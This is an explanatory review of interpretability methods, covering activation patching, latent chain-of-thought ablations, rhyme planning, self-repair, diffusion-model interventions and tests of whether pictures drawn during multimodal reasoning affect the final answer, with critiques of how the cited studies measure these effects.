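Nobody knows the true route from question to answer inside a large language model, so it is hard to check whether a patching method gives the right verdict. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, built small networks in which the route is fixed. The aim was to make generated text carry evidence of an internal state, but the tests of that state are useful in their own right. Each network takes four numbers from 0 to 15 and computes:

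```
z₂     = (a + b + c) mod 16
z₃     = (5 × z₂ + d) mod 16
answer = z₃ mod 8
```

"Mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. The part that computes z₃ receives only z₂ and d, and the part that gives the answer receives only z₃, so no bypass is possible.

| Intervention | Predicted result | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same-state and sham | The answer stays the same | The act of intervening disturbs the network |
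| Wrong-state | The answer changes as the inserted value implies | Later parts do not use the value of z₂ |
| Set z₃ directly | The answer follows the new z₃ | The last part does not use z₃ |
| Add 8 to z₂ (mod 16) | z₃ changes but the answer does not | z₃ does not depend on z₂ as designed |

The same-state control performs the same operation as the wrong-state test but writes back the value that was already there, so it measures the effect of the interference alone. Five feed-forward networks and three transformers passed every kind of test, with 28,672 cases for each network.

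Adding 8 to z₂ shows that a necessary step can appear irrelevant. For the inputs 1, 1, 2 and 1, z₂ is 4, z₃ is 5 and the answer is 5. Changing z₂ to 12 makes z₃ 13, and the answer is still 5. A researcher who looked only at answers would see no effect, although the network uses z₂ to compute every answer. Of the 15 values that could replace the original z₂, one leaves the answer unchanged, so even a perfect test with random replacements would change only 93% of answers.

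Models that learn their own way of solving a task are much harder to test. Belay also trained three transformers on the answers alone, and all three solved the task perfectly. In the one selected for analysis, linear probes at 20 locations recovered z₂ with at most 24% accuracy, which is above the 6% expected by chance but below the 70% required for attempting an intervention. The network may have stored z₂ in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or solved the task another way.

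### Reasoning steps made of numbers

Some models reason without writing anything between the question and the answer. The training method Coconut feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input instead of converting it into a word. Another method, CODI, trains a model to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. Researchers cannot edit such steps as text, so they have to change the values in the hidden states.

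*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tested both methods on three underlying models, from GPT-2 to a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Each model took six hidden steps. The study replaced one step with zeros, let the model compute the rest and recorded how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, the rate reached 10% to 20% or more for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly stayed below 10%. Middle steps often mattered more than the others, and stronger models changed their answers less often.

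The hidden reasoning may still matter even where these rates are low, because if later steps can draw on several earlier ones, losing one may do little damage. When the study altered one step and read out the model's predictions at each later step, the effect often skipped the steps in between. In Coconut models, early steps often had their strongest effect directly on the last step. In models that reason in words, at least 60% of the measured influence was between neighbouring steps, compared with 33% if it were spread evenly.

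The study also stopped the models early and decoded an answer after each hidden step. On CommonsenseQA, each model solved most of the questions it ever got right within the first few steps, while on GSM8K the total often kept rising until the sixth. But a question counts as solved from the first step that yields the right answer, even if a later step yields a wrong one. Six independent random guesses among CommonsenseQA's five options would include the right one 74% of the time. The decoded answers are not independent guesses, but the CommonsenseQA totals probably make them look more settled than they were.

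Replacing a step with zeros doesn't predict a specific new answer, as the patches in the lookup task do, so a changed answer could mean lost information or general disruption. The study compared zeros with five other replacements, including the average state and random noise. In the two cases shown, both with a CODI model, the same steps tended to matter most, though the weaker replacements changed fewer answers. The location of the sensitive steps is therefore more reliable than the exact rates at which answers changed.

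### Rhymes planned in advance

Ordinary language models can also hold a plan that they never write down. In the best-known example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Anthropic researchers found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. They then injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. It often changed the rest of the line to lead up to that word. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some.

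In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same behaviour in open models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They gave a model a first line ending in, for example, "fright", and patched in hidden states from the same line ending in "fear". They patched either the rhyme word or the line break after it. If the second line then rhymed with "fear", the patched state had influenced the choice of rhyme.

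In the largest model of each family, linear probes could predict the upcoming rhyme from activations at the line break. But patching those activations changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where it did so in up to 63% of completions. In that model, patching the original rhyme word stopped changing the rhyme at around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to change it. The other models kept relying on the rhyme word itself and did not use the rhyme information present at the line break.

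The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. Replacing the states at every layer of the line break raised the rate only to 67%, so patching a single layer had nearly the same effect as patching all of them. As controls, Ma and Rui inserted zeros or states from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and almost no completions took the new rhyme. But they ran these controls at the rhyme word, not at the line break, which the main finding concerns.

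They also traced the effect to five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching all five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. Testing one head at a time would have missed all five, just as removing one sentence at a time can miss a redundant pair.

A model can identify a rhyme in advance without planning the whole line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters often identify a rhyme ahead of time but seldom plan far ahead. A stricter criterion for planning is that the future word must influence the words before it. In simpler tasks, some of these models had features for a coming word, such as "accountant", that caused them to write "an" instead of "a".

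### States the model would never produce

A patch can create a hidden state that never occurs in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, and one run produces the point (1, 0) while another produces (0, 1). A patch that combines the first coordinate of the first run with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods produce such states, and they note that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15.

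A patched hidden state may differ from those the model normally produces. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if that part activates a route the model never uses on real inputs. Checking for an answer predicted in advance works well for ruling out random disruption, but it cannot rule out this problem, because the patch may still produce exactly that answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this risk by planting hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which patches depended on them. They also tested a method that searches the hidden states for the direction that best changes the output. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the method's successes ran mainly through the planted routes, except when the routes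 kept every neuron within its normal range. Measuring how unusual the patched state looked did not reliably expose these cases, and on this task the false successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones were.

A better check was to hold later neurons within their range on natural inputs and see whether the effect disappeared. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found no successful patch of a complete hidden state that relied mainly on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring for the lookup and rhyme experiments, which also copied complete states. But the check detected at most 2.6% of the false successes when each neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual. Complete states can still form such combinations with their surroundings, as when the states for Zorvin are placed in a transcript that contains Grunkum.

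### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also hide the effect of an alteration. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour across many later layers in different models, though the repair was imperfect and noisy. If later layers compensate for a patch, the output may barely change even though the patched component normally affects it.

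Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent repair is not a response to damage. Suppose an early component adds 10 to the output, and a later one always subtracts 30% of whatever the early one contributes, so the output is 7. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one subtracts nothing, and the output falls to 0. The loss is 7 rather than 10, which looks like partial repair, although the later component follows the same rule as before.

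In one experiment, researchers changed the signal in one or two important neurons by graded amounts while four models judged statements true or false. Of the 81 later components examined, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the change. Of these, 52 opposed the original signal and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the response at two intermediate strengths fairly well. The responses were no longer proportional when the changes were larger than those between natural inputs.

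If a later component always counteracts the early one, the loss of 7 correctly measures the early component's total effect in normal operation, though its direct effect is larger. If a backup switches on only after damage, the loss understates even the total effect in normal operation. Removing a component completely cannot distinguish these cases, because it tests only one strength. Weakening its signal in steps can, because a component that always counteracts it would respond in proportion from the start, while a backup would stay inactive until the signal fell far enough.

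## Disturbing a diffusion model part-way through denoising

A diffusion model's intermediate steps are noisy drafts of the whole picture or video. The same disturbance can completely change the output at one denoising step and have no effect at another, so timing matters more here than in most of the tests described so far.

### How one state leads to the next

At each denoising step, a network takes the current state, the noise level and the prompt, and computes a slightly cleaner state.

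```
random noise ──> state 1 ──> state 2 ──> ... ──> finished picture
      ▲             ▲            ▲
      └─────────────┴────────────┴──── prompt
```

A language model can attend to any earlier sentence of its reasoning, but a standard diffusion sampler passes only the latest state from one step to the next. If a researcher replaces that entire state, the later steps still receive the prompt (and the source image, if the model animates a still image), but nothing from the earlier steps. The state as a whole must therefore affect the output, so the informative questions are which of its features matter and when.

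To read a half-noisy state, researchers decode the model's current guess at the finished result. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, give the formulas for flow matching, the method behind many current video models:

```
state:          x_s = (1 − s) · x₀ + s · x₁
current guess:  x̂₀  = x_s − σ_s · v(x_s, s, c)
```

Here x₀ is the clean video, x₁ is pure noise, and s falls from 1 to 0 during generation. The network's output v estimates x₁ − x₀ from the state, the step and the prompt c. The noise level σ_s equals s in this setup. Suppose one pixel has a clean value of 1 and a noise value of −0.6. Halfway through, its state is 0.2. A perfect network would output −1.6, and the guess would be 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.

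Real guesses are less exact because many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy state. The network is trained to output an average of them, so early guesses look blurry.

### A nudge that persists early and vanishes late

Suppose the finished "picture" is a single number, either +1 or −1, and both are equally common. The boundary is at 0, so a sampler with no randomness of its own takes every positive state to +1 and every negative state to −1. A researcher subtracts 0.2 from the state:

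| When | State before | State after | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1 instead of +1 |
| Late | 0.8 | 0.6 | +1, as before |

The late nudge leaves the output unchanged even though the sampler uses the state at every step. As with the misplaced lamp, this is not evidence that the sampler bypasses the state.

Sensitivity to a fixed nudge can peak partway through generation. Let the state be the final value plus random noise whose standard deviation, σ, shrinks during generation. A nudge of 0.2 flips only states between 0 and 0.2, which make up 2.5% of states when σ is 3, 4.8% when σ is 1, and 0.2% when σ is 0.3. The nudge has little effect at first because the noise is so large, and little effect by the end because almost no states are close to the boundary. This peak occurs even though nothing in the system resembles reasoning.

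Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, so a state determines only the probability of each ending. In this example, the probability of reaching +1 from state x is 1/(1 + e^(−2x/σ²)). When σ is 1, the nudge from 0.1 to −0.1 lowers that probability from 55% to 45%. When σ is 0.3, the nudge from 0.8 to 0.6 leaves it above 99.99%. Testing the early nudge therefore requires many rollouts from each state.

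Real pictures also differ in more than category. In *Causality–Δ*, Rezvan, Gille and colleagues (2026) analyse flow matching for data that form several clusters. Where one cluster dominates, the flow is approximately linear, so a small nudge has a proportionate effect on the result. It might change the shading of a horse without turning the horse into a truck. A disturbance can therefore seem to vanish when the researcher compares categories, yet still be visible when they compare pixels.

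### Critical windows and re-noised images

Theorists use the term "critical window" for the period when a disturbance can change the category of the output. Raya and Ambrogioni introduced the idea in 2023, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) summarise their work in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*. Early in generation, all outcomes share one basin, which later splits into separate basins for different categories. Interventions around the split can change the category, while similar ones at other times have much smaller effects. *Blink of an eye* (2025) shows that for two round clusters of data, the window surrounds a single point and does not widen as dimensions are added. This fits the one-dimensional example, where sensitivity peaks when the noise is as large as the distance from either end state to the boundary.

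Researchers look for such windows in real models by adding a chosen amount of noise to a finished image and then denoising it. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) did this with about 100,000 ImageNet samples. Beyond a certain noise level, the image's class suddenly changed, but some of its low-level features remained.

Even a perfect model would sometimes return a different class. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) treats the original class and the new one as two independent draws, given the noisy image. If q_s is the probability of class s given that image, then:

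```
P(same class) = Σ_s q_s²
```

For a noisy image that is 90% likely to be a cat and 10% likely to be a dog, the class stays the same 82% of the time. If the image is pure noise and there are ten equally common classes, the class stays the same 10% of the time. These rates are the right baseline for a re-noising experiment, although imperfect samplers and classifiers will shift them.

*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) applied the equivalent of text rollouts to a small image model with ten classes. Khilar paused 320 images at 12 noise levels and restarted each one 12 times from every level, 46,080 restarts in total. An image counted as settled once at least 11 of 12 restarts matched its original outcome at that noise level and all lower ones. Noise falls during generation, so the median image settled whether it would show a vehicle or an animal, at a noise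 level of 2.4, before it settled its exact class, at 1.1.

Zhang and colleagues found that a step can have a large immediate effect but little influence on the outcome. They added noise to images, then denoised them using DiT-XL, an image model that normally receives a class label, without giving it the label. On a scale from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), the class began to change at about 0.5. Yet the label altered the network's output most at about 0.2, which comes later in generation, when the class is usually settled. In Stable Diffusion 3, both effects occurred close to 1. Zhang and colleagues predict that these effects will occur at higher noise levels in stronger models, but two models are weak evidence, and the same number on this scale represents a different mixture of image and noise in each.

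The same methods now extend to text diffusion models. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) re-noised Wikipedia passages, and its theory predicts that correlations between changed words extend furthest at the point where the overall category changes. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) derives a way to locate the window using the overlap between a noisy text and the model's guess at the clean one.

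### Altering features at different stages

Random noise can show when an image is easy to change, but not which feature changes it. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) edited specific features of Stable Diffusion v1.4. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few active features out of thousands. Many of these features match something recognisable, such as "apple" or a cartoon look.

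To control composition, the researchers strengthened an object's feature in one quarter of the image and suppressed it elsewhere, so they knew in advance where the object should appear. To control style, they added a style feature across the whole image. Each edit lasted for one stage of generation.

| Stage | Object appears in the chosen quarter | Image moves closer to the chosen style | Visual change caused by the style edit |
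|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

(The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style. The figures here follow its table.)

An object would land in the chosen quarter 25% of the time by chance, so composition could be controlled early and was mostly settled by the middle stage. The style results are harder to interpret because an edit counted as successful if the image became even slightly more similar to the target style, which a random change might achieve about half the time. Early style edits succeeded 69% of the time by this measure, but in the example images they mainly rearranged the scene. Middle-stage edits succeeded most often and changed the image moderately.

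Tinaz and colleagues also varied the strength of the composition edits, setting it to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final stage. These values aren't directly comparable, because each stage had its own autoencoder and the edits scaled with the size of the hidden state. Still, weaker edits might explain part of the drop from 80% to 35%. The middle-stage images suggest that weaker edits aren't the whole explanation, because the edits visibly changed them. In one case, an attempt to move a large book to the top left turned a teacup in that corner into a second book without moving the first.

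Tinaz and colleagues attribute the need for strong early edits to leakage. They edited the narrowest part of the network, but skip connections carry information from earlier layers directly to later ones, bypassing the edit. The model also makes a second prediction at each step without the prompt, and they suggest that this prediction weakens the edit. A failed edit could therefore mean either that the feature was already settled or that the original information reached the output another way.

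They could also predict the rough layout of the finished image from hidden states at the very first step, when the model's guess showed nothing recognisable. The predicted and actual regions overlapped by 0.26 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Yet this early stage was when edits could move objects, so an outcome can be partly predictable before it is fixed.

Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, changed the prompt instead of the hidden state. They began with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and had a vision-language model judge whether the final image showed the addition. Across five models and about 800 concept descriptions, weather, season and style had to be added early, while age and gender could usually be added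 around the middle, and accessories later still. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be added earlier than common ones, such as a cat in a living room.

This result could be consistent with that of Tinaz and colleagues, who controlled style best in the middle of denoising, though the two seem to conflict. Görgün and colleagues keep the new prompt in place until the end, so an early switch also acts throughout the middle. They measure the latest point at which a change can begin and still succeed, while Tinaz and colleagues measure the effect of a change confined to one stage. A style could need both an early start and continued support in the middle. Switching the prompt for only a few steps and then restoring it would make the two experiments easier to compare.

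### Noise in a video model that solves puzzles

Video models can solve some visual puzzles, such as showing a figure's route through a maze. According to the chain-of-frames hypothesis, the reasoning happens from one frame to the next. Wang and colleagues argue that it mainly happens across the denoising steps, a process they call chain-of-steps.

Their main model is VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of the open video model Wan2.2 with extra training on reasoning tasks. It takes 50 denoising steps to produce a video of about 100 frames. They compared two disturbances:

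- **Noise at step:** random noise replaces every frame at one denoising step.
- **Noise at frame:** random noise replaces one frame at every denoising step.

Noise at one step cut the score on a reasoning benchmark from 0.685 to below 0.3. Wan2.2 without the extra training scores 0.371. Noise in one frame lowered the score much less. In a separate measurement, noise altered the model's representations most around steps 20–30. Wang and colleagues infer that noise at that point disrupts an almost finished solution.

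Noise at one step destroys the whole draft. Noise in one frame leaves about 99% of the draft intact at every step, and the network can rebuild the missing frame from its neighbours. Wang and colleagues explain the frame result this way. But because the two disturbances destroy such different amounts of information, comparing them reveals little about whether the model works step by step or frame by frame.

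Pure noise also never occurs halfway through normal denoising, when the network receives a mixture of video and noise. The remaining steps are too few and too small to build a video from nothing. Khilar found that overstating the noise level by 10% at every step visibly changed how a model's images settled, and pure noise at a middle or late step is a far larger mismatch. The collapse in the score shows that later steps need a partly denoised video, which would be equally true of a model generating a simple picture, such as a bowl of fruit.

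Suppose a researcher replaced the whole state with the state from another run of the same puzzle at the same step. This would erase all the work of the original run's earlier steps, just as pure noise does, but the sampler would finish the other run's video and the average score would stay at 0.685. Losing that work therefore does not by itself lower the score. Pure noise lowers it because the sampler cannot use the noise as a replacement.

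The peak at steps 20–30 is similarly ambiguous, since the one-dimensional example also peaks in the middle. The decline afterwards is puzzling if the noise replaced the entire state, as the paper's formula indicates, because the last few steps could hardly remove the noise. The peak comes from measurements of representations, not benchmark scores, so it may not coincide with the greatest damage to the answer.

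Wang and colleagues also decoded the model's guesses at each step. In 72% of 200 examples, these showed several candidate solutions at once, such as two faint routes through a maze or superimposed versions of an object. They argue this is exploration rather than ordinary blur, because the candidates make sense for the task and appear more often in the model trained for reasoning. But a guess that averages over possible outcomes would also show two faint routes if both remained possible. Training for reasoning could have narrowed the possible outcomes to a few sensible ones without teaching the model to compare them.

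In another, more specific experiment, they swapped the hidden state at a single layer between two runs with different objects at the first denoising step. A swap at one of the middle layers could reverse which object the model picked out. This held for ten pairs of objects and five random seeds. The experiment is a form of activation patching with a predicted result, and it shows that a choice can depend on the first step, long before sensitivity to noise peaks.

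Other results suggest that frames matter too. Wang and colleagues, who describe the frames as a scratchpad, found that the score fell to 0.663 when they cut the number of frames to 17 and to 0.619 when they cut it to 5. A version that produced only one output image scored 0.581. By contrast, a version with 4 denoising steps instead of 50 still scored 0.605, even though it used the reasoning training at only half strength. This result is also relevant to models that generate their reasoning images in few denoising steps.

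Steps and frames are compatible explanations. *Memento* (2026) points out that each denoising step updates the whole clip, and that the update to each frame depends on the current estimate of every other frame. Information can therefore pass between frames within each step. The evidence from Wang and colleagues counts against a strict version of chain of frames, in which the model completes one frame before starting the next, but it does not rule out that the order of events across frames plays a part in finding the solution.

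### A gentler disturbance and matched controls

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) used a disturbance that the model can handle. They tested the standard Wan2.2 model on mazes, using 40 denoising steps. At a chosen step, they took the model's current guess, added back the amount of noise appropriate to that step, and continued denoising. The resulting routes differed from the original by at most 25%, compared with 68% between runs from different starting noise. Earlier re-noising and larger mazes produced more variation.

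The model's guesses supported the same conclusion. On 163 small mazes, the pattern of movement in the guess at step 5 was already 93% similar to the final one, and by step 10 the two were almost identical. Newman and colleagues conclude that the model commits to a route in the first few steps and then mostly refines the picture.

This is much earlier than the peak at steps 20–30 of 50. Harder puzzles may take longer to settle, as Newman and colleagues found with larger mazes. But noise can also wreck a video long after its outcome is settled. The pure-noise test measures how easily the video can be wrecked, while re-noising measures how easily the model switches to another route. Re-noising is also limited, because it deliberately keeps the current guess and so favours the route already in it.

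Newman and colleagues also found that video length limited what the model could solve. On mazes that needed 10 to 13 moves, selecting promising early guesses gave a 16% success rate. Using the last good frame of one video as the start of the next raised this to 67% but took up to three times as much computation. The model could evidently plan short stretches but needed more frames to complete a long route.

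Several controls would give a fairer comparison of steps and frames:

| Control | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| Add noise back to the current guess at the level that belongs to the step | A change of solution from damage by an unnatural state |
| Replace the same number of frame states in different arrangements, such as 20 frames for 5 steps and 5 frames for 20 steps | The direction of the disturbance from its size |
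| Start from pure noise with a schedule designed for only the remaining number of steps | Lost work from a mismatch in the noise level |
| Insert the state from a puzzle with a different answer | Transfer of that answer from general disruption |
| Disturb an early frame in some runs and a late frame in others | Influence that runs forward through the video from influence in both directions |

Two papers on other diffusion models show why disturbances in different time windows need to be the same size. *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (2026) disturbed an image model in separate time windows. Disturbing the window from 200 to 110, counting down to the finished image, changed the sample dramatically, while disturbing the windows from 400 to 300 and from 300 to 250 did much less. But the windows had different widths, and the paper compares the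 images by eye. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) used windows of exactly three steps in a text model. In each window, it removed self-conditioning, which feeds the model's previous guess back in as an extra input. The damage to the text was greatest when the window was centred around steps 16 to 20, and smaller when it came earlier or later. Because all the windows were the same length, the length of the disturbance cannot explain that peak.

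The most direct test of when a video model settles on an answer would be to insert the state from another puzzle. Suppose two mazes look identical except for one wall, so that the correct route goes left in the first and right in the second. A researcher could copy the state from the second run into the first, trying a different step each time, while keeping the prompt and opening image of the first maze. If the figure goes left after an early swap but right after a later one, the step where the result changes is where the state begins to outweigh the prompt and image. Swapping only the first half of the frames, and then only the second half, would show where in the video the route is stored.

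## Removing or degrading the pictures a model draws while reasoning

Some models draw a picture while working on a question, read it back, and then answer in words. Given a maze, for example, ThinkMorph writes a little text, draws a route on the maze, reads the drawing, and lists the moves. The tests in this section alter or remove the picture the model reads back, to find out whether the answer depends on it. Noise injected during denoising instead disturbs a picture that is still forming. Unlike an edited sub-prompt in an image pipeline, an altered drawing doesn't automatically carry forward into the output, because the output is text. The model can also bypass the drawing and answer from the original image and its own earlier text.

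### One picture, nine versions

In *Sketch, Don't Paint*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) kept the question and ThinkMorph's text before the picture fixed, and varied only what the model read back. Four of their benchmarks went through every version. VSP consists of grid mazes with holes to avoid, VisPuzzle and BLINK-Jigsaw are jigsaw puzzles, and MMVP asks about visual details that models often misread. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

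| What the model reads back | VSP | VisPuzzle | BLINK-Jigsaw | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its full picture (49 denoising steps) | 72.2 | 71.8 | 63.3 | 81.3 |
| A full picture from a new noise seed | 71.2 | 72.3 | 64.7 | 81.0 |
| The original seed, 8 steps | 69.7 | 72.3 | 68.0 | 81.3 |
| The original seed, 4 steps | 57.8 | 71.5 | 66.0 | 81.3 |
| The original seed, 1 step | 39.0 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 80.7 |
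| Nothing (omission) | 24.2 | 71.5 | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| A blank grey canvas | 23.5 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 79.3 |
| A copy of the input image | 27.3 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 82.3 |
| Raw noise | 20.3 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

On the mazes, omitting the drawing cut accuracy from 72.2% to 24.2%. The grey canvas and the copied maze lowered it by almost as much, although both left a picture in place. ThinkMorph's accuracy therefore depended on the route in the drawing, not just on the extra computation from reading any picture. On the other three benchmarks, the only statistically significant change was the drop in accuracy that raw noise caused on MMVP.

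Eight rendering steps were nearly as good as 49 on the mazes, so most of the later steps refined details that the answer didn't depend on. Lu and colleagues describe the one-step render as a noisy copy of the maze without a legible path, yet ThinkMorph solved 39.0% of mazes with it and only 27.3% with a clean copy. The noisy picture probably contained traces of a route that the model could use but a person could not see. If so, a picture can affect an answer even when someone monitoring the model can't read it.

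### How much the answer varies anyway

The second row of the table serves as the unaltered rerun, because its picture is just as complete as the original and differs only in its random noise. Lu and colleagues counted how often each altered run gave the same answer as the original:

| Agreement with the original answer | VSP | VisPuzzle | BLINK-Jigsaw | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture from a new seed | 61.2% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
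| Omission | 16.8% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 97.0% |

Two full pictures led to different routes in 38.8% of mazes, even though accuracy differed by only one point. A maze can have several correct routes and many wrong ones. Omitting the picture changed 83.2% of the answers, far above the 38.8% baseline.

On BLINK-Jigsaw, answers given without the picture matched the original answers slightly more often than answers given after redrawing it in full, so removing the picture changed the answer no more than redrawing it did. With 41 denoising steps removed and eight left, ThinkMorph gave the original route in 65.8% of mazes. The cut changed the plan no more than a new seed would have, which supports using the shorter render.

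### Causal, decorative and harmful pictures

Lu and colleagues use McNemar's test to compare accuracy with and without the pictures. They call the pictures causal if leaving them out lowers accuracy, decorative if it makes no significant difference, and harmful if it raises accuracy. ThinkMorph's pictures were causal on the mazes and decorative on the two jigsaw benchmarks, on MMVP, and on a set of bar-chart questions from ChartQA.

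On VStar, which asks about small details in large photographs, leaving out the pictures raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9%, a gain of 6.8 points (95% interval 2.0 to 11.6). The gain averaged 5.5 points across six text-only runs with different seeds.

One possible reason is that pictures take up space in the model's context. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) compared chains of reasoning with and without their pictures, keeping the text identical. As the number of pictures grew, the chains without them did as well or better, which the paper attributes partly to interference from irrelevant visual tokens. But this can't be the main explanation on VStar, because the eight-step drawing takes up as much space as the finished one and ThinkMorph scored 64.4% with it. Something in the finished picture seems to have misled the model. On 18 questions, the model was right with only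 one of the two drawings, and on 15 of those it was right with the eight-step drawing.

The category names can mislead. A harmful picture also affects the answer, so "causal" here means "helpful". A decorative picture may also affect answers, since McNemar's test detects only a net change. On ChartQA, omitting the picture lowered accuracy by less than a point, but only 78.6% of the answers stayed the same. Lu and colleagues attribute the changes to random variation in the text, yet two text-only runs agreed 86% of the time. The picture could account for some of the remaining gap if its effects on individual answers cancel out in the accuracy score.

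A picture can fail to affect the answer because the model draws it too late. On 41% of the BLINK-Jigsaw questions and 28% of the MMVP questions, ThinkMorph stated its answer before drawing the picture, and it kept that answer in 98% of those cases. On the other questions, the picture may only have repeated what the model could get from the text and the original image.

This kind of redundancy creates a problem for some definitions of faithfulness. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), which studies models that zoom in on parts of an image, requires both the text and the visual steps to be causally relevant to the answer. Each must also contain enough information to derive the answer independently. A model that fully met the second condition could still answer from the text without its pictures, so an omission test could class the pictures as decorative.

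### Why noise can hurt when omission does not

On MMVP, omitting the picture lowered ThinkMorph's score by 0.3 points, while replacing it with raw noise lowered the score by 8.3. The omission result shows that the model did not need its drawing. The noise result shows that ThinkMorph still processes whatever is in the picture's place, and that an input unlike anything it normally draws can lower its score. If Lu and colleagues had run only the noise test, they might have wrongly concluded that the model needed its drawing, because a drop in score after corruption does not prove that the original picture was needed.

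Adding noise to a picture doesn't prove that the model used the picture's original content. Noise implies no particular new answer, so there is no predicted result to check. A better test would replace the picture with a clean, plausible one that supports a different answer.

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, came closer to this. Their models choose what to draw on an image, such as a line or a highlight, and an external program draws it and returns the result. In one condition, the program returned a natural-looking but wrong drawing that was relevant to the question. In another, the models planned their drawings but got nothing back. Qwen3-VL-32B's results on the two sets of questions about 3D scenes average out as follows:

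| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in text only | 60% |
| Drawings planned but not returned | 58% |
| Ordinary drawings returned | 57% |
| Wrong drawings returned | 40% |

The model got no benefit from the ordinary drawings but followed the wrong ones. Yan and colleagues conclude that whether a picture is useful and whether a model depends on it are separate questions. The effect was much smaller across all 1,200 problems, where wrong drawings lowered the four models' accuracy by 0.9 to 4.5 points compared with ordinary drawings. The wrong drawings also changed the meaning of 33% to 54% of the answers, though these percentages mean little without a baseline.

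The ordinary drawings were often faulty too, which may be one reason they didn't help. An automatic judge scored them about 0.6 out of 1 for carrying out the requested operation.

A model trained to draw may fail to continue when the picture is omitted. Chen and Huang (2026), in *SelfThinker*, note that ThinkMorph can stop at the point where it would draw. In their tests without drawing, it scored 44.7% on MMVP, no better than the 49.0% it scored when they replaced the photograph with a grey canvas. Lu and colleagues had the model continue writing past that point, and it scored 81.0% on the same benchmark. The two studies also differed in their prompts and scoring, but a gap this large suggests that most of the apparent loss came from the model stopping early. A researcher who compared the 44.7% with ThinkMorph's score when it draws could easily have concluded that the picture drove the answer,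 even if it was only decorative.

### Removing text and pictures from a longer chain

In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SenseNova-U1, a model that alternates between text and pictures and gives its final answer as a picture. In a sliding-block puzzle, for example, it describes the next move, draws the board after that move, and repeats until the puzzle is solved. The researchers trained the model on 250 kinds of computer-generated task and tested it on 100 kinds, half of which it had not seen in training. Programs scored the results from 0 to 1.

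| Alteration to the trained model's run | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.638 |
| Intermediate text removed | 0.533 |
| Intermediate text contradicted, such as "left" changed to "right" | 0.530 |
| Strong noise added to the intermediate picture | 0.190 |
| Intermediate picture removed | 0.099 |

Contradicting the text did no more damage than removing it. If the model had closely followed the false directions, they should have done more damage by leading it to wrong moves. The model probably took its directions mainly from the pictures.

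Noise did less damage than removal here, whereas on MMVP it did more. The noisy picture may have left part of the board visible, and it also kept a picture where one would normally appear. Neither alteration is reliably milder, which is a good reason to run both.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the pictures matter more than the text as a working record, and the size of the difference supports this for the trained model. However, the 0.099 is hard to interpret because 209 of the 300 tasks in the full collection have only one output picture, the answer itself. If the test has a similar mix, about 70 of its 100 tasks have no intermediate picture to remove. Average scores on those tasks would have kept the overall score above 0.44, even with zeros on the rest. Either the test contains far more multi-picture tasks than the collection, or the model drew extra pictures, or the alteration affected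 more than the intermediate steps.

### What a model relies on and what a task requires

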